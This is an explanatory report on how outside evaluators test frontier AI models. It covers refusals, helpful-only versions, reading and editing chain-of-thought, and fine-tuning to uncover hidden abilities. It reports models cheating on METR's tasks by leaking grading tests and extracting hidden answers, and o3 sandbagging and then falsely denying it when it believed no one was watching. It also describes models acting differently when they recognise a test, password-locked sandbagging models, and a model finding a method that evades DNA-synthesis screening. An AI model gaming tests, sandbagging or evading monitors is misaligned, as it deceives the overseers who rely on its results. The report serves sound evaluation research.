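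Refusals caused SecureBio more trouble when the model had to carry out tasks with software tools. One set of nine tasks, called ABLE, follows a protein-design project that could serve peaceful or harmful ends. The checkpoint refused most of these tasks so often that SecureBio struggled to draw conclusions from the remaining runs.

Many of the refusals also contained help. On the ABLE planning task, the checkpoint stated a refusal in every run, but in many runs it then researched an "alternative" plan that met many of the criteria for the original one. On another task it refused but kept using its tools, and sometimes finished the task. SecureBio also asked it to design DNA fragments that would evade DNA-synthesis companies' screening of orders. It refused wholly or partly in 23 per cent of runs, but even in those it typically submitted a partly correct answer. An evaluator who only searched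 the outputs for phrases like "I can't help with that" would have counted all these refusals as successes for the safeguards.

Three SecureBio biologists also spent about 22 hours talking with the checkpoints. The models usually gave general direction but withheld practical detail, although a harmless-sounding reason for asking could weaken a refusal. In two of the biologists' specialties, refusals made it hard to tell how much the models knew.

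SecureBio tested the checkpoints with their filters off, so it couldn't judge how well the finished product would be protected. It also did not systematically try to jailbreak them. It ran BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. The later checkpoint refused fewer of the harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 had, but GPT-5.4 was tested with its filters on, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how accurately the new model would refuse in use. Overall, SecureBio judged that the model's potential to help experts plan something sophisticated remained a critical concern.

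OpenAI described the same test more favourably than SecureBio did. In the GPT-5.5 system card, the safety report that accompanied the launch, OpenAI wrote that the checkpoints had stronger guardrails than its previous leading model. SecureBio reported that the checkpoints' behaviour was consistent with that of earlier models such as GPT-5.4.

### Removing the refusals too

SecureBio tested the model with the filters off but the refusals left in, so it could not measure the model's full ability or the product's full protection. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was better equipped to measure ability, because OpenAI gave it a GPT-5.5 checkpoint with reduced refusals for its own biology tests, along with one that represented the launch version. The Center compared both with a helpful-only version of the older GPT-5 and found no sign of a broad increase in biological capabilities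 relevant to national security.

Bowen and colleagues explain that developers may teach a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, in which case the developer has to make a helpful-only version specially. The base model, which comes out of the first and longest stage of training, has no refusal training either, but it is a poor substitute because it has learned to continue text rather than follow instructions. If an evaluator asks it a question, it may respond with three more questions. A low score from a base model may therefore mean only that it hasn't been trained to answer.

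A model described as having no safeguards may still refuse requests. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had reported tests "without guardrails" on models that still refused, and that Anthropic had used "low-refusal" versions without stating how often they refused. An evaluator who receives a helpful-only model should therefore begin by measuring its refusal rate. It is also worth checking that the extra training hasn't damaged the model's abilities. In Bowen and colleagues' experiments with Meta's openly available Llama 3 models, helpful-only training greatly reduced refusals and left scores on the chemistry questions intact.

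For OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio got both a launch candidate, with its filters off but its refusals intact, and a helpful-only version, which SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls "railfree". The launch candidate refused the DNA-screening task outright. The railfree version set a record on it, reliably finding a known method that evades one commercial screening program, though the method would be inconvenient in practice. An evaluator with only the launch candidate would not have known that the model could do this. The two versions were much closer on a task that the candidate did not refuse, rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. The candidate recovered 82 per cent of the original tools' performance and, by OpenAI's account, the railfree version recovered 85 per cent.

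A low score from a helpful-only model is better evidence that the model lacks an ability than one from the other versions, but it isn't proof. The evaluator may have been bad at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound because better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more ability. The model might also be sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, and evaluators look for signs of that in its written reasoning.

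A helpful-only model has no safeguards, so evaluators can't use it to find out whether the safeguards hold. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards separately, after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of trusted organisations. The model refused 66 per cent of the high-risk BioTIER prompts and answered 99 per cent of the safe ones, which gives a Youden's J of 0.65. The best models refuse more than 90 per cent of the high-risk prompts.

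### When the test itself fails: METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) received even more access and information when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, access to the raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent. It also answered a risk questionnaire and told METR about internal incidents involving the model.

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes successfully half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. The model cheated on some tasks, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected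 cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. This made the estimate unreliable, because it depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
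| As success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

Each method has a fault. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data from several of the longest and most informative tasks, and the top of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the bottom. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also doesn't specify in its report whether they came from the final checkpoint or the railfree version.

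The problem was cheating, not refusals, so a version without safeguards could not have solved it. METR thinks its prompts and the wording of its tasks may have affected how often the model cheated. OpenAI suggested that training the model to be persistent might have made it carry on past the limits of a task. The UK AI Security Institute saw attempted cheating in 12 per cent of runs in its own cybersecurity tests, so the behaviour was not limited to METR's tasks.

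On the most important question, METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing what it had done, and OpenAI had reported this to METR. METR drew some reassurance from this, because it suggested that the company would notice something worse. But that reasoning holds only while models misbehave in ways the monitoring can catch. METR warned that if later models appear better behaved, they may have learned to evade the monitoring, and that testing a model before release cannot show whether they have unless the evaluator has deep access to the developer's internal systems.

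METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also points out that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What these levels cost the developer

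A developer can easily provide an ordinary pre-release interface, because the model is already running on its servers. The main burdens are keeping an unreleased product secret and having staff available to help the evaluators. OpenAI asks evaluators to sign non-disclosure agreements and offers to pay them or subsidise their use of the model, although some decline the money. Switching off the filters should add little work, because they are separate programs.

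Giving evaluators access to a helpful-only model is riskier, because anyone who stole an evaluator's login could get answers to dangerous questions without a jailbreak, at least until the developer noticed and closed the account. The weights would stay on the developer's servers, but the answers alone could do harm. OpenAI requires strict security for this kind of access. Bowen and colleagues add that making a helpful-only version outside the usual training process can itself create a security risk, though they think developers can manage it by tightly restricting who may use the model.

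Some developers already run much of this risk because they make such versions for their own tests. OpenAI used a helpful-only model in its assessments of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025, and invited outside biologists to try scenarios on it. Anthropic used low-refusal versions to test Claude 3 and 3.5 for knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. To share such a model with an evaluator, these developers would need more security and staff time but would not have to train a new model. Other developers would have to build one first. The European Union's Code of Practice gives signatories a reason to do so. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarizes the Code's examples of adequate access as including the versions of a model with the fewest safety mitigations.

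## Reading the model's reasoning

When a helpful-only model fails a test, the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model lacked the ability or failed on purpose. Its written reasoning may show which. A developer can withhold this reasoning, summarise it, show it in full, or let the evaluator change it and see what the model does next.

### What each form of access can settle

If a model gives a wrong answer to a question about growing a virus, an evaluator who sees only the answer would record the same failure whatever the cause. The raw chain of thought might show the cause. It might contain a wrong temperature, which suggests the model lacks the knowledge. It might show that the model answered vaguely because the question looked dangerous, which is a refusal that the answer doesn't reveal. Or the model might work out the right answer, write that a high score could lead its developer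 to restrict it, and then give a wrong answer, which would be sandbagging.

A summary of the model's reasoning helps an evaluator if it mentions why the model acted as it did. The evaluator can conclude little from a summary that doesn't, because summaries leave out most of the text, possibly including the sentence that gave the reason.

| Access to reasoning | Why did the model fail? | Did it recognise the test? |
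|---|---|---|
| None | Only open refusals are visible | Unknown, unless the answer mentions it |
| Summary | Known if the summary gives the reason | Known if the summary mentions it |
| Raw chain of thought | Usually clear, if the text is readable and honest | Known if the model wrote it down |
| Raw chain of thought, with the right to edit it | The evaluator can test whether a stated reason affected the result | The evaluator can test whether recognising the test changed the model's behaviour |

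Charnock and colleagues classify reading the chain of thought as black-box access, but editing it requires more. The evaluator has to replace the model's reasoning with altered text and have the model continue from there. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) notes that standard black-box access doesn't allow this.

A model's reasoning can reveal things that are very hard to find in its actions. OpenAI found that an automated monitor caught far more cheating when it could read an AI agent's reasoning as well as see its actions. A reviewer who has only the code may miss a bug planted in 10,000 new lines, but the bug is much easier to find if the agent has written that it intends to cheat.

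Such monitors make mistakes, however. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's deception monitor caught 84 per cent of the deceptive conversations in an internal test set. Of the conversations it flagged, 81 per cent were deceptive.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 shows that an evaluator can draw conclusions from a model's raw reasoning but still has to take some things on trust. METR had three weeks, and OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning in some of the assessments and gave it all the background information it had asked for. METR tentatively judged it unlikely that GPT-5 could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, sabotage AI development or mislead researchers about its abilities, or copy itself and survive outside its developer's control.

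This judgement rested partly on GPT-5's time horizon, which METR estimated at 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. That was in line with the trend and seemed far too short for the model to pose any of the three dangers. A modest score is reassuring only if the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, so METR had a monitor based on OpenAI's smaller o4-mini model review 789 runs. The review found no clear evidence of sandbagging.

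If the monitor never missed a case, 789 clean runs would rule out a sandbagging rate above about 0.4 per cent, by the 3/n rule. METR's staff also read some of the reasoning and found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that it was being tested and even changed its approach to suit the kind of test, which mattered to the result. In one run it correctly identified the task as METR's "Fix Embedding" challenge, but in others it named the wrong test or organisation. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that AI review of the reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

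This evidence depends on the transcripts showing the model's real reasoning. If OpenAI had penalised the model in training whenever it wrote about deceiving people, a sandbagging model might have produced the same 789 clean transcripts. METR couldn't rule this out by reading more transcripts, so it asked OpenAI, using what it called an assurance checklist. The system card summarises the assumptions METR needed and gives examples of OpenAI's replies.

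| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training had not given the model a reason to hide information or otherwise made the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model's ability to sandbag or sabotage research was not a large jump over existing models | The abilities METR measured fitted the trend for the computing power used in training, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
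| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance |

METR used GPT-5's reasoning to judge whether its test scores were reliable, and used those scores to assess the risks. Without the first assurance, the clean transcripts would have been weak evidence that GPT-5 was trying, and the time horizon might have understated its ability. METR also relied on the third assurance, because otherwise it would have had to allow for someone with OpenAI's tools getting a much better score. METR acknowledged that it had not taken rigorous countermeasures and that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined its tests. It thought this would have required an unlikely leap in ability, a view based partly on OpenAI's answers.

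The answers were still valuable. METR said the background information gave it much higher confidence than it had in its previous pre-release evaluations. A developer also takes a risk by putting a false statement in writing, because an employee or a later investigation might expose it. But the public could not hold OpenAI to its exact words because, according to Lucas Sato of METR, the published report left out the specific language of the checklist. It also left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

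The wording that did appear is also narrow, because an assurance that there was no "direct" pressure on the reasoning does not exclude indirect pressure, for instance if rewarding good answers also changed how the model reasoned. METR has continued to rely on this kind of information. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it counted OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought as reassuring.

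### Rewriting o3's reasoning

Reading a model's reasoning can show that it gave a reason, but not that the reason affected what it did. Apollo Research also tested GPT-5 before its release, with limited access to the raw reasoning. In one test, the model was under pressure to falsify a log. It did so in 3.4 per cent of runs when Apollo gave it a mild goal, such as keeping an aircraft in service, and in 20.7 per cent when Apollo told it that the goal was its only measure of success. GPT-5 often cited the strong wording as its justification. Across all its tests, Apollo found that GPT-5 was less likely to mention being tested in the runs where it deceived someone.

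That pattern might mean GPT-5 behaved better because it thought someone was testing it. It might also arise if the most artificial-looking scenarios happened to be the least tempting. To separate these explanations, an evaluator has to change what the model has written about being tested and keep everything else the same.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint project in which Apollo and OpenAI had already done this with an earlier model, o3. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. A new kind of training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the share of runs in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for something like honesty rose from about 2 per cent to about 5 per cent, so the drop in covert actions might reflect either greater honesty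 or a better ability to spot honesty tests.

Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn explained the design of the editing experiment in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*. In runs where the model had written that it was being tested, the researchers removed those remarks and had the model write its reasoning again until none remained. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 per cent to 24.2 per cent. They then inserted such remarks into runs that had none and let the model continue, and the rate fell from 24.5 per cent to 18.6 per cent.

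So o3 behaved worse when its reasoning didn't mention a test, which means tests it recognised would have made it look safer than it was. Removing the remarks about tests brought the rate of bad behaviour almost exactly to that of the runs that never had them. Inserting remarks closed only about half of the gap, perhaps because an inserted sentence influences a model less than a conclusion it has reached itself. These changes in the rate are more informative than the rates themselves. Because o3 seldom mentioned a test, its ordinary runs without such remarks should have averaged about 13 per cent, so a figure of 24.5 per cent suggests that this experiment used more tempting scenarios or counted bad behaviour more loosely.

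The experiment required access to the model's raw reasoning, both to find the remarks and to edit them out and restart the model from the same point. Prompts alone would not have been enough. An evaluator can write in the prompt that the situation is real, but this changes the scenario, and a model may well take the assurance as a sign of a test. A prompt also can't delete a thought that the model later has. OpenAI led most of the training and provided most of the infrastructure. Apollo led the evaluations and could read the hidden reasoning for about six months.

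Anyone can run this kind of experiment on a model whose weights are public. In 2026, researchers made similar edits to the reasoning of eight such models, and most of the models hardly changed their behaviour. The o3 result may therefore not hold for other models. Outsiders can't check a closed model unless its developer lets them edit its reasoning.

### Why developers keep reasoning private

Developers mainly fear that rivals will train on the reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines distillation as training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival can do it without permission by opening many accounts, sending large numbers of questions and training on the replies. Raw reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows how the stronger model reached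 its answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls raw reasoning a prime target.

O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI tested how much the exact text of a model's reasoning matters by training student models on programming and defensive security work. The students that learned from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries. This supports the common practice of giving customers a summary.

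Developers present secrecy as both a safety measure and a commercial one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities, which people could use to cause serious harm in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI makes a similar case about offensive hacking skills. Anthropic's commercial motive shows in its complaint that distillation lets companies imitate leading models in a fraction of the time and cost.

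Developers reported several large campaigns in 2026:

- In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* lists reasoning steps among the things DeepSeek was after, in more than 150,000 requests.
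- The same month, Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning, TechInformed reported.
- In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning that had begun by early July. The operators did not break into any database. They manipulated their conversations with the models instead.

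These accounts come from the companies that say they were the victims, but three competitors have described much the same activity and have worked to stop it. In October, Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Hiding the full text may protect a developer less than these figures suggest, because Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that attackers who train their models further can do as well with approximate reasoning as with the full text.

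O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it in order to notice when an automated process is going wrong. Whether or not that objection holds, the risk of distillation is a much better reason for hiding reasoning from the public than from a few evaluators. Distillers collect hundreds of thousands or millions of replies, while METR's monitor reviewed 789 runs. A developer can also cap the number of replies an evaluator receives, as OpenAI did with Apollo, and forbid the evaluator to share them. Someone could still steal the evaluator's account, but the same cap would apply to them.

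Raw reasoning can also embarrass a developer. In one of Apollo's tests, o3 had to judge whether an earlier transcript of its own showed sandbagging. It recognised the sandbagging at once, reasoned that nobody was monitoring its thoughts, and reported that there had been none. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage among the risks of deeper access. Developers don't give it as a reason for secrecy, so outsiders can't tell how much it influences them. The contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 treat the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential, so an evaluator needs written approval to quote its reasoning.

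Sharing raw reasoning carries about the same risk of distillation for a careful developer as for a careless one with an equally capable model. The risk of embarrassment depends on what the model has written, but a careless developer could train the model to write more innocent-looking reasoning, then show it to evaluators with little risk of embarrassment. Access to raw reasoning is therefore weak evidence of commitment unless the developer also says how it trained the model and somebody can check.

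### When the reasoning misleads

Even honest reasoning can be hard to follow. Hobbhahn said that o3 used words such as "overshadow" and "vantage" in ways nobody could explain, and dropped the phrases that connect one thought to the next. The longest transcript was about as long as *Macbeth*. The model might consider lying, wonder what the grader wanted, think about something unrelated, and then act without making clear which thought had led to the action. About six people spent several days just reading the reasoning to be sure that the covert actions they counted were deliberate. Counting less strictly would have roughly doubled the rates of covert action.

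A model may also act for reasons that it never writes down. METR studied this by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, a monitor could almost always tell from its text that it had used one. This is encouraging for detecting complicated plots, which a model would probably have to work out in writing, but less so for simple choices, such as picking a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test, which may need no written reasoning.

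Models do not yet seem good at disguising their reasoning on request. OpenAI found in 2026 that they struggled to control what they wrote in it, even when told they were being monitored. Larger models had more control, though. Training could also teach a model to conceal its intentions unprompted. The researchers who trained o3 not to scheme tried to avoid this by rewarding only its actions during reinforcement learning. Hobbhahn conceded that earlier training on examples with good reasoning had put some pressure on what o3 wrote in its own.

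Evaluation awareness is the most pressing case. In Apollo Research's tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was being tested in 54 per cent of runs on the strictest count, and Hobbhahn said he could no longer trust its scores. The evaluators could at least see the problem in that case, but a model that writes about tests less often may be less aware of them or may have stopped mentioning them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5 per cent of cases and stated awareness in 0.8 per cent. That comparison required access to the model's activations. Apollo therefore recommends that evaluators with only black-box access assume the model always knows it is being tested.

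## Fine-tuning the model to find hidden abilities

A model's written reasoning may not show that it is underperforming on purpose. Fine-tuning is another way to find out what the model can do. The evaluator trains the model to do well on a task and measures how much its score rises. If very little training produces a large improvement, the model probably had the ability already.

### How training works as a test

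In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator supplies example tasks, each with a good answer. The loss for each example is the sum of −log p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token, so the loss is high if the model would rarely have written that answer. Training reduces this loss, often by going over the same examples many times. The evaluator then tests the model on new tasks of the same kind.

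Suppose a model solves 10 per cent of a set of programming problems, then 60 per cent after training on one worked solution. A single solution contains too little about programming to explain the difference. More likely, the model could already program and the training changed its habit of answering badly.

An evaluator who cannot supply good answers may still be able to recognise them, for example by checking whether a program runs correctly. The evaluator can then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the tasks many times and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

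Some companies sell fine-tuning to customers, as Microsoft has done for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The customer uploads examples, and the company can filter out harmful ones. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, suggest testing a model before and after fine-tuning to check that adapting it for a new use hasn't made it less safe. Filtered fine-tuning may be enough for that test. But an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities needs examples that a filter would reject, such as correct answers to questions about handling pathogens.

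Charnock and colleagues place such unfiltered fine-tuning at their grey-box level. Their white-box level also lets evaluators train the model with their own loss function, so they can decide what counts as an improvement as well as which examples to use. For instance, an evaluator could penalize changes to the model's answers to unrelated questions, to limit the training's side effects.

### Password-locked models

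To check whether fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities, researchers need a model they know is hiding one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the result with the model's score when it had the password.

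The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and four main tasks: programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice exam questions. For the tasks with long answers, training on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer conveys little information and is easy to memorise. Training on one subject also tended to unlock others, even when each had its own password.

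Poor demonstrations worked less well. Locked models trained on a weaker model's demonstrations did better than that model but often stayed far below their own full ability, however many examples they got. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem will arise whenever a model is better at a task than anyone who could write the examples.

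Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak at mathematics that training had few good solutions to reinforce. In one method, the researchers collected 640 attempts per round and trained on the best 64. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 tries, there is about a 6 per cent chance that a round of 640 includes a success.

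Real hidden abilities may also be harder to unlock than these. In a toy experiment, models that learned the password from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models that learned it later. Greenblatt and colleagues did not study developers who deliberately protect a hidden ability against fine-tuning.

### Knowledge that training should have removed

Developers can try to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, a process called unlearning. If unlearning only makes the knowledge harder to reach, the model may pass a test based on prompts and still be dangerous. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Meta's Llama 3 8B and saved eight versions of the model for each method. They added one version that other researchers had published, then attacked all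 65 with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering, which means changing a model's weights or activations. Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering.

The test consisted of multiple-choice questions about biological knowledge that someone could misuse. The original model got 70 per cent right, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. The table gives the results for the best version from four of the methods.

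| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who could only prompt the model would have concluded that representation rerouting had worked, but tampering recovered nearly all the lost knowledge. Tamper attack resistance withstood tampering best, but it made the model's writing much less fluent.

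Relearning can't explain much of the recovery, although some of the training texts were biology papers and may have taught the models the material again. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points, and 64 texts are unlikely to teach a model enough to improve that much on a broad exam.

These results also matter for models that stay on the developer's servers. People keep inventing jailbreaks after a model's release, and an evaluator can't test those in advance. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two forms of fine-tuning extracted at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed attacks that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as those attacks on 60 versions. Fine-tuning may therefore give a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks could extract,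 although Che and colleagues studied versions of only one small model. *TamperBench* (2026) has since combined many tampering attacks and defences in a single toolkit, which makes it easier to test other models in the same way.

### A contest to find sandbagging models

The studies of password-locking and unlearning measured how much ability researchers could recover from models they knew were hiding something. An evaluator usually doesn't know whether a model is hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute that came closer to an evaluator's situation. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to work out which two, and on which tests. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are meant to detect signs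 of deception in a model's activations. In a second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models.

The red team made both sandbagging models by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama to imitate one with 8 billion parameters. Cedar imitated the smaller model on almost every task unless it received a password. Oak did so only on hacking challenges, underperforming when its list of tools had the usual four-space indents and performing at full ability when the indents were two spaces wide.

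The red team also tried to make the three honest models look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages as it reasoned. Yew was the small Llama with extra layers that did nothing, so it seemed oddly weak for its size.

To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for both models that were sandbagging and at 50 per cent or less for those that were not.

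| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the blue team had judged only one model correctly, and it named Cedar as the only one fit to deploy. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model, so reading the transcripts didn't expose it. Prompting was misleading, because even prompts that seemed irrelevant could raise honest models' scores as much as Cedar's or more. The probes did point to Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

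Training gave much clearer evidence about Cedar. Training on a single correct demonstration from a test restored its full performance on that test. But the blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than expected from random guessing. It had no time to train Oak on a hacking challenge, so it trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement in its hacking, and wrongly cleared it. After the contest, the researchers trained Oak on one hacking demonstration, and its score rose by 35 percentage points.

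Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help uncover hidden abilities. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on the other tests mostly fell too. Earlier work, including *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, had unlocked password-locked models with this kind of training, and also with a few demonstrations. Taylor and colleagues point out that the earlier studies often used training data much closer to the tests. A model that never refuses may still sandbag, so a helpful-only model can only partly substitute for fine-tuning.

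The red team had trained its models directly to underperform, so they didn't have to reason about when to do it. A model that did have to reason about this might reveal it in its written reasoning, or might resist training better than a password-locked model. The contest had one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round, so it can't show how often each method would succeed in general.

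### Revealing an ability or teaching one

Oak also shows how fine-tuning can mislead. The trigger unlocked only 13 points of hidden performance, but training added 35. The other 22 points must have come from something else, such as new learning or ability that even the unlocked model didn't normally use. An evaluator who didn't know the trigger would have seen only the 35-point gain and might have greatly overestimated Oak's hidden performance.

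Training clearly taught the models to do better on a tic-tac-toe test, where most models' scores rose almost to 100 per cent. The opponent always responded in the same way, so a model could succeed every time by repeating the demonstrated moves. Honest models sometimes improved on harder tests too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, which is one reason the blue team kept suspecting it.

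Evaluators can guard against this by using very few examples, or by giving the same training to a model they trust and seeing how much it improves. The blue team did both, and the trusted model gained 10 points on one reasoning test, so a gain of that size was weak evidence of a hidden ability. Evaluators can also test whether training on one task improves performance on others. Cedar improved on other tasks, but so did the trusted model, while Oak didn't.

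Evaluators testing whether a model is deceptive need to know whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it. They don't need to know this when testing what a thief could do with stolen weights, because the thief could train the model as well. If attackers can only send prompts, newly taught abilities will make the model look more dangerous than it is.

Training might also fail against a more capable model. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model might perform well on tasks it recognises as training and go on sandbagging elsewhere. The model might also fail so consistently during reinforcement learning that there would be no successes to reinforce. Open-ended work such as research is difficult to train on because there may be nobody who can write a good example answer.

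### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, anyone could download them and train away their refusals, and OpenAI could not take them back. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in dangerous areas of biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical experts, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

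The ordinary model scored zero on long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20 per cent. The trained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had added training data for that skill. Training made little difference on hacking tests. The ordinary model had never refused them, and it failed mostly because of general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too early.

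On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on all the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger threshold, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. These results contributed to the decision to release the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have underestimated the worst case, because their training sets were small and the model had only simple tools. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models they used for comparison, but this would tend to make gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them.

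OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers read an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question its authors. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. SecureBio also tested the adversarially trained model and found that it generally did better than an ordinary version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 but was less reliable than o3.

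METR (2025) stresses that its review was narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight as adopted and one as partly addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for when a model reaches the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. METR could therefore comment on how well OpenAI had trained and tested the model, but could not check the results against OpenAI's own standard.

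### What it costs, and who has allowed it

Training on one demonstration takes little computing power, but extensive reinforcement learning can be expensive. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, and they don't report what OpenAI itself spent. Fine-tuning also takes the evaluator's time, and the blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on hacking.

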